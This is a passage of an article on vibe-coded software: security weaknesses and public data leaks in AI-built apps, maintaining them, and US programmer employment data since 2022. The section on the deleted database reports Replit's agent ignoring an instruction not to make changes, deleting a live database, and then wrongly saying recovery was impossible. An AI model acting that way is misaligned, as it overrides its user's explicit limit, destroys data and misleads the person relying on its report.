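*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) looked for many kinds of weakness and found 1,186 in its collection of apps. The most common kind, broken access control, affected 64 per cent of the apps. Most domain experts build small apps, which had fewer weaknesses on average than very large ones (2.13 against 12.38) but more per thousand lines of code (0.85 against 0.22).

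These rates are hard to compare with those of professionals. Panko's figures imply that one to three errors per thousand lines remain in professional software after testing, but that includes errors of every kind, most of which do not help an attacker. The small apps may therefore have had more security weaknesses than tested professional code, but nobody seems to have audited both with the same method. The comparison is also getting harder because professionals now use the same models.

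Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested whether it helps to ask for security. He had Claude Code build six web apps twice, from requests that were identical except that one of each pair ended with a list of security requirements. He then checked the apps with automatic tools and by hand:

| | Without the security list | With the security list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed weaknesses in six apps | 51 | 24 |
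| Average per app | 8.5 | 4 |
| Any rated critical or high? | yes | no |

The experiment was small, and each app came from a single attempt, without the corrections a user would normally ask for. But the model could clearly write safer code than it did by default, and the office manager, unlike a professional, probably would not know to ask for it. Only manual testing found the most serious weakness, so an automatic scan could not have fully replaced an expert.

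Some app-building tools now run security scans themselves. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) found problems in several of seven early prototypes, such as missing sign-in checks and passwords written into the code. It also notes that Lovable offers a security scan that can fix some weaknesses automatically.

### Apps left open to the public

Other apps leaked data because nobody had restricted access to them. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Among these were a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations and an app with conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility. Axios confirmed several other cases, including the exposure of a Brazilian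 bank's internal financial information.

Five thousand of 380,000 is 1.3 per cent, but this is not the share of all such apps that leak, because Red Access counted only public ones, and many of those were meant to be public. Red Access's numbers also vary between reports. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which draws on the magazine WIRED, describes more than 5,000 apps with practically no security, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data.

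The companies disputed the findings. Lovable and Base44 said they could not check them because Red Access had not given them the apps' addresses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44's spokesperson said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public.

Masad was right that a public app is not evidence of a fault in Replit. But on some of these platforms, apps were public by default, and people who had never published software may not have known they could change this. Red Access also found that Google had indexed many of the apps. The platforms could prevent many of these leaks by making apps private by default, even without better models.

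### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it online. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent answered that it was impossible, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

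Masad apologised, called the deletion unacceptable, and said that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Professional teams have done this for decades. Programmers test changes on a copy, and usually only a few people or programs can alter the real data.

Lemkin had given a clear instruction, and he could see at once that something was wrong. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but an instruction in a conversation only makes a deletion less likely. Denying the agent access to the live database prevents it. Replit, unlike Lemkin, could have been expected to know this, and it changed its product within days.

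### The app a year later

Most experiments end when the program runs. For software that other people use, the harder part comes later, when the rules change, something breaks, or the person who made it moves to another job.

Even trained people can struggle to understand code they did not write. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared computer science students who used a coding agent with others who used a chatbot. The 59 students had more than five years of coding experience on average. Those with the agent were more productive but understood their programs less well. In the first task, they sent about 6 messages on average, while the chatbot users sent about 12. When they had to extend the program, they needed about 7 messages, while the chatbot users needed 5. The agent's code was useful at first, but the students found it harder to build on because they did not understand it. This fits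 Naur's view that the main product of programming is the programmer's understanding.

Non-programmers never had that kind of understanding to lose, but they have more trouble knowing whether their program is sound. In the survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers were more likely than professionals to let the AI take the lead, and more likely to skip checking for quality or be confused about it. But they also agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise.

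Feng, Santos and colleagues (2026) use such problems to argue in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* that AI only seems to democratise software. They distinguish access, the ability to produce a program, from control, the ability to inspect, judge, maintain and take responsibility for it. AI gives many more people access, but they argue that control may become concentrated among those who understand software and those who own the models, computers and platforms that everybody else depends on. A user could then build a program but be unable to repair it or challenge a decision by the company that hosts it.

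Feng and colleagues draw their evidence from a single panel discussion at Oregon State University in April 2026. The panelists were academics and an Nvidia director, all experts in AI or software. None was an accountant or nurse who had built something with an agent and tried to keep it running. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that one panel cannot support general conclusions, so their paper is best read as an argument.

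The AI tool that wrote a program can also explain, test and repair it. Users who don't understand a line of code can ask about it, which they could not do with a COBOL manual. Some evidence suggests that repairs have become less of a burden. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months, although this may partly be because people started using it for other kinds of work.

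The screwdriver comparison also confuses the model with the program. Nobody can open a language model and repair it, but the leave app is ordinary code that another programmer or a rival company's model could take over. It is easier to move than most low-code diagrams, and much easier than the HyperCard stacks that Apple abandoned. Feng and colleagues have a stronger case when an app depends on one company for its database, sign-in and hosting, because moving the code then solves only part of the problem.

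An agent's help depends on someone asking for it. Four things could happen to the leave app within a year:

| What happens | Who notices | What an agent can do | What a person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payroll system changes the layout of the file it accepts | Everyone, when the transfer fails | Read the error message and correct the file | Check that no days went missing or counted twice |
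| A new law gives part-time staff more leave | Someone who follows employment law | Change the calculation | Interpret the law and correct past requests |
| Someone finds a way to read the medical reasons | Perhaps nobody | Find and close the gap, if asked to look | Find out who saw the data and tell the people affected |
| The office manager leaves and the company closes the account that runs the app | Employees, when they cannot sign in | Nothing, until someone gives it access | Decide who owns the app now |

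Agents are best at handling faults like the payroll one, because the failure is visible and a computer can check the repair. The change in the law produces no error. An agent that regularly read new legislation might spot it, but somebody would still have to set that up, pay for it and act on the warning.

### Faults that better models can remove

Better models should remove many of the faults in generated apps. If a model can write safer code when a user asks for it, its maker can train it to do so every time. Models are also likely to get better at noticing missing access rules, testing unusual cases and asking about ambiguous requirements. App builders can help by refusing to publish a database without access rules, keeping development away from live data, and making new apps private. Most of the failures researchers have counted so far are of these kinds, so current failure rates are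 a poor guide to apps built a few years from now.

This will not settle who is responsible for an app. Meske and colleagues list "responsibility gaps" among the risks of vibe coding. Under European data protection law, for example, the organisation that decides how to use personal data is responsible for protecting it, whoever or whatever wrote the software. A hospital cannot pass that duty to a model, or in practice to a nurse who made an app without telling anyone. IT departments cannot look after apps they don't know about, and Red Access found the exposed apps while looking for AI tools that employees were using without their employers' approval.

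Professional programmers are mostly no more personally accountable than nurses, and few would pay for the damage their mistakes cause. The difference is that a company with professional developers usually keeps a list of its systems, has someone review each change, and names a person to call when something stops working. A professional who vibe-codes a tool and leaves it running on a forgotten account creates the same problem as the office manager.

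Companies can therefore extend these arrangements to domain experts without turning them into programmers. A platform could block an app from being published until somebody agrees to own it, and prompt for a new owner when that person leaves the company. Microsoft already lets administrators reassign "orphaned" workflows in a similar way. The personnel manager could own the leave app, since the important decisions are about leave, and have an agent repair it. The manager would still need someone from IT to confirm that the medical reasons were private, because a leak wouldn't be visible to someone using the app.

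## Programmers' jobs since 2022

Domain experts can now build some of the programs they used to request, so companies might need fewer professionals. In May 2025, American employers did report 30 per cent fewer computer programmers than three years earlier. But they also reported 10 per cent more software developers, a much larger group whose job includes designing the software:

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
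| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16 per cent |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11 per cent |
| Software testers | 196,420 | 199,800 | 186,740 | −7 per cent |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 111,400 | 113,330 | +2 per cent |
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2 per cent |
| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | −0.2 per cent |

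Laurie Voss, who writes as Seldo, reported in July 2026 that the number of programmers fell by 16 per cent in a year while the number of developers grew. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics confirm this. The 2022 figures come from its *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), the 2024 figures from its release for that year, and the newest from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

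The 16 per cent, though, is closer to the average yearly fall over three years than to the fall in the last year alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases each estimate on six rounds of answers collected from employers over three years. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 share four rounds, so most of the difference between them comes from replacing answers from late 2021 and early 2022 with answers from late 2024 and early 2025. An article in the Bureau's own journal warns that these estimates "are not designed for making comparisons over time".

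In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, the number of full-time programmers fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then rose to 352,000 in 2025. A household survey's estimate for such a small occupation can easily change that much by chance. Both surveys show fewer programmers in 2025 than in 2022, but they differ on the change from 2024 to 2025.

Coding agents began to get good at long tasks around November 2025, and neither survey covers much of the time since then. The most recent count of developers, Bessen's, is for February 2026, only a few months later.

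The Bureau's forecasts have become less optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 174,700 more developers in 2035 than in 2025, a rise of 10 per cent. That is still about three times the rate for all occupations, but each of the last two editions has lowered the figure:

| Forecast period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
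| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to 2033 | +17.9 per cent | −9.6 per cent |
| 2024 to 2034 | +16 per cent | −6 per cent |
| 2025 to 2035 | +10 per cent | −7.3 per cent |

The first row is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The second combines O*NET's *National Employment Trends* with the BLS's *Computer Programmers*. The newest figure for programmers is from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which reproduces BLS data.

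These forecasts are of little use for judging whether AI will transform the occupation, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that it won't. In the notes to *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau's economists explain that they project past relationships forward and assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. If it advances much faster, they write, their methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

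### Fewer openings for young developers

Payroll records are more up to date than the official surveys and show workers' ages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They used earlier ratings by GPT-4 to rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, then divided the occupations into five groups.

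For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations had about 89 in June 2026 and the other three had about 110. Because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe employment of young workers in exposed occupations as 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

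The 19 per cent covers all the exposed groups, which include office workers such as bookkeeping clerks as well as programmers. The results hardly change when the researchers leave out every computer occupation. The clearest figure for software developers alone is from the first version of the paper, in August 2025. The number of developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20 per cent below its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had grown.

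The total effect is still small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a 19 per cent gap among them amounts to less than 2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

Employers mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and starting salaries in these occupations did not fall noticeably. Among developers, the pay of 22-to-25-year-olds grew somewhat faster than that of older colleagues for a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

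They also used data from Anthropic on what people ask Claude to do, which separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Workers over 40 gained slightly where people mostly asked for help. This pattern fits AI better than a general slowdown, although the data cover only how people used one company's model.

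Job advertisements for software developers show the same trend. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses a database of nearly all American online vacancies to compare how junior and senior developer vacancies changed after ChatGPT appeared. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both equally. Junior vacancies fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones. For example, if senior vacancies had dropped from 100 to 70, junior vacancies would have dropped from 100 to about 60.

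The relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. Most of the rise in experience requirements came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles. In the junior vacancies that remained, employers put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI skills. Vacancies are only a rough measure of hiring, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it, but this matters less when comparing junior and senior jobs in the same occupation.

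Voss quotes larger falls from a report by the investment firm SignalFire. Since 2019, entry-level hiring had dropped by 65 per cent at big technology companies and by 75 per cent at young start-ups. Engineers rose from 46 to 55 per cent of hires over the period the report covers, but companies still hired fewer engineers if total hiring fell by more than about 16 per cent. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for all of the fall in entry-level hiring.

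### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Several other changes affected the software industry at about the same time, and critics of the payroll study raised most of them as soon as its first version came out. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others blamed over-hiring at technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that companies were hiring and dismissing few people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job.

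American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Many software companies spend borrowed or invested money for years before they make a profit, so higher rates give them a reason to stop growing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity is weak, because it comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Better evidence against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

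**Over-hiring.** Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level. It then fell by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

Those figures cover all exposed occupations, however, and software companies were still hiring heavily in 2021 and early 2022. The 20 per cent fall in employment among young developers is measured from their peak in late 2022, at the top of a hiring boom, so part of it would probably have happened without language models.

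**Tax.** From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. They had to spread the cost over five years, or fifteen if the work was done abroad. Suppose a company took in $1 million and spent all of it on American developers. It made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21 per cent federal tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for American work in 2025.

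This rule gave companies a reason to hire fewer developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that young workers also lost ground in occupations outside computing, which the rule hardly affected. The rule is therefore a poor explanation of the overall pattern, but it could still have had an extra effect on developers. It applied to senior as well as junior salaries, so on its own it would not make companies prefer experienced people. But companies that stop growing tend to keep the staff they have, which hurts beginners most.

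**Offshoring.** Companies that learned to manage American developers working from home may have found it easier to hire cheaper developers abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring can hardly explain those losses, but it may still explain some in programming, which is among the easiest kinds of work to send abroad. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and lost employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to apply the same method to payroll data, the link remained.

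The payroll result weakens most when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, which cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. They think this adjustment may remove part of the effect of AI, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach from books. But disrupted schooling during the pandemic could also have made recent graduates less attractive to employers.

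### Studies that found little effect

The gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations were 2.2 points behind those in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample over a similar period. The survey's margin of error runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead, so the true gap could be zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's weights explain some of the difference. ADP's customers are also larger than the average American firm.

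*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development. The paper found no significant change in pay or hours, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on the pay and hours of people with jobs by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about people who never got a first job, and it does not cover the coding agents that followed.

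Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of junior developers, but they do not show by how much. The vacancy study is the best evidence because it compares junior and senior jobs in the same occupation. Even so, a shortage of money at the same time could also have made employers more cautious about hiring beginners.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Public argument has concentrated on layoffs, which are a worse guide than hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, looked into layoffs that companies or reporters had attributed to AI. They are computer scientists who argue that AI will change the economy gradually, like earlier technologies, and in every software case they examined they found another likely cause:

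- Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, and its founder Jack Dorsey credited AI. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap, which runs the app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI, but an investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and Snap had lost money every year since 2017. The cuts included 150 jobs in its augmented reality division, whereas AI would probably have affected programmers across the company.
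- Intuit, which sells accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with AI companies. Reporters connected the two, and its chief executive denied it.

In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, 21 per cent had made large job cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and another 39 per cent had made smaller ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. In another survey, 59 per cent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial trouble.

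New York requires companies to file a notice before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 the state added a box to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee maker Nespresso. Its 46 laid-off workers were 0.2 per cent of the total of about 25,000.

That figure is probably too low. A chief executive who mentions AI to investors sounds modern, but citing it on a government form invites questions from officials, unions and the press. The true figure probably lies between what the forms and the press releases suggest. Neither source records graduates whom companies decided not to hire, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that AI's effect works through slower hiring. They offer good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass layoffs among programmers, but that evidence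 does not address the decline in junior jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lack of layoffs to software work being a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". For the leave-approval app, a company first has to decide what should happen when a request runs into next year's allowance. Someone then writes the program. Finally, someone has to connect it to payroll, satisfy the people responsible for medical data, get employees to use it and answer for it when it fails. AI has greatly shortened the second stage, but they argue that better models alone will not do the same for the other two. They also cite Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who thinks chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but do not see the 90 per cent of the work that turns it into a product.

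### The case for large losses

The "won't" in their title is a forecast, and some people who build or test AI systems expect the opposite. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and explained why in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to the remaining ones or to similar jobs. Amodei thinks this will be harder with AI because it can do many kinds of mental work, including the work in the jobs people would move to. He also expects AI to improve faster than people can retrain.

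Amodei's last reason is that when a model is bad at some part of a job, its developers can collect examples of the failure and train the next model on them. On this view, deciding and delivering are only the parts that AI developers have not worked on enough yet. His company profits if customers believe this, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

Seldo's assumption that agents will eventually take over the whole cycle of software work rests on a similar view, that there is no structural barrier to it. On the main benchmark of real bugs in existing programs, the best models went from fixing about 50 per cent to about 95 per cent in two years. They scored about 59 per cent on harder versions, which make it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. Scores on the first benchmark started at a similar level, so it is reasonable to expect more progress, even though companies'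 own work has proved much harder for agents than benchmarks.

Voss still expects plenty of work for developers because Voss also assumes that the need for software has no practical limit. Dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they cannot afford better ones, and many small businesses run on a spreadsheet, a group chat and somebody's memory. Voss accepts that anyone who rejects this assumption will probably think the profession is doomed, and cites developers' high pay as evidence for it. High pay shows that companies want more developers than they can easily find at today's productivity, but not how much more software they would buy if it became ten times cheaper.

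Even if the need for software is unlimited, people who aren't professional programmers might meet it. With a good enough agent, the dentist's receptionist could build the new website. Amodei's case and Voss's optimism therefore both depend on who does the work that junior programmers used to do, and the employment figures provide little evidence about that.

### Senior programmers or domain experts?

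Most of the evidence suggests that junior programmers' work has moved to senior programmers who use agents. Voss describes the traditional junior job as turning well-specified requests into mediocre code. An agent can now write that code, and senior developers were already writing the requests and reviewing the results. That shift should produce fewer junior jobs and steady or growing senior employment, which is the pattern payroll records showed for developers in 2025. Job vacancies also fit, since employers kept the same job titles but asked for more experience.

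A move to domain experts would reduce the need for developers of every age, at least in companies that do not sell software, because accountants and nurses would write their own programs. But so far, employers have kept hiring experienced developers. The Bureau also expects some of the work from lost programmer jobs to stay in the profession. It wrote in *Computer Programmers* that higher-skilled programming tasks would probably shift to other workers, "such as software developers".

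Web development is the most likely exception. A shop owner who would once have paid someone to build a simple website can now describe it to an AI app builder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers* mentions that AI may let workers in other occupations do basic web development, and forecasts growth of only 4 per cent for web developers by 2035. Employers reported 21 per cent fewer web developers in 2025 than in 2022.

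But other explanations also fit this fall. Website kits with ready-made templates were already common before ChatGPT. The number of web and digital interface designers grew by 16 per cent over the same three years, and some of them may be former web developers with a new title. The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, who make up about 18 per cent of web developers, so it would show a fall if some developers had left their jobs to freelance.

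Companies that replace bought software with home-made tools could provide more direct evidence. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, whose chief executive announced in 2024 that it was dropping products from Salesforce and Workday, two large software suppliers. He explained in 2025 that Klarna had brought its data together in its own system and still bought some software from other suppliers, and that it had not replaced the dropped products with a language model, as many people had assumed. If that is typical, the work moves from the supplier's programmers to the customer's, and little of it goes to domain experts such as accountants and nurses.

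Domain experts are clearly building more software, as the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. But neither company's data show how many of these programs replaced a professional's work and how many, like a lawyer's tool for sorting one set of contracts, would otherwise have gone unwritten, as the programs in the "invisible" backlog of the 1980s did. Job advertisements might provide evidence sooner. If employers began asking accountants and nurses for experience building software, while advertising fewer developer jobs in the same companies, that would be good evidence that work was moving from programmers to domain experts.

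Bookkeeping is among the more exposed occupations in the payroll study, so some of the young domain experts who could learn to build accounting tools are also finding it harder to get a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. If this explanation is right, an accountant with twenty years' practice is well placed whether or not she ever writes a program, while a new accounting graduate is in much the same position as a new computer science graduate.

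Voss expects the surviving job to be the "product engineer", who works out what people want and directs agents to build it. He or she would earn about $240,000 a year, by Voss's estimate. A developer could become one by learning how a payroll department works, and an accountant by learning how to run software that other people depend on. Employers chose the second route in the 1950s, when they turned their accounting staff into programmers.
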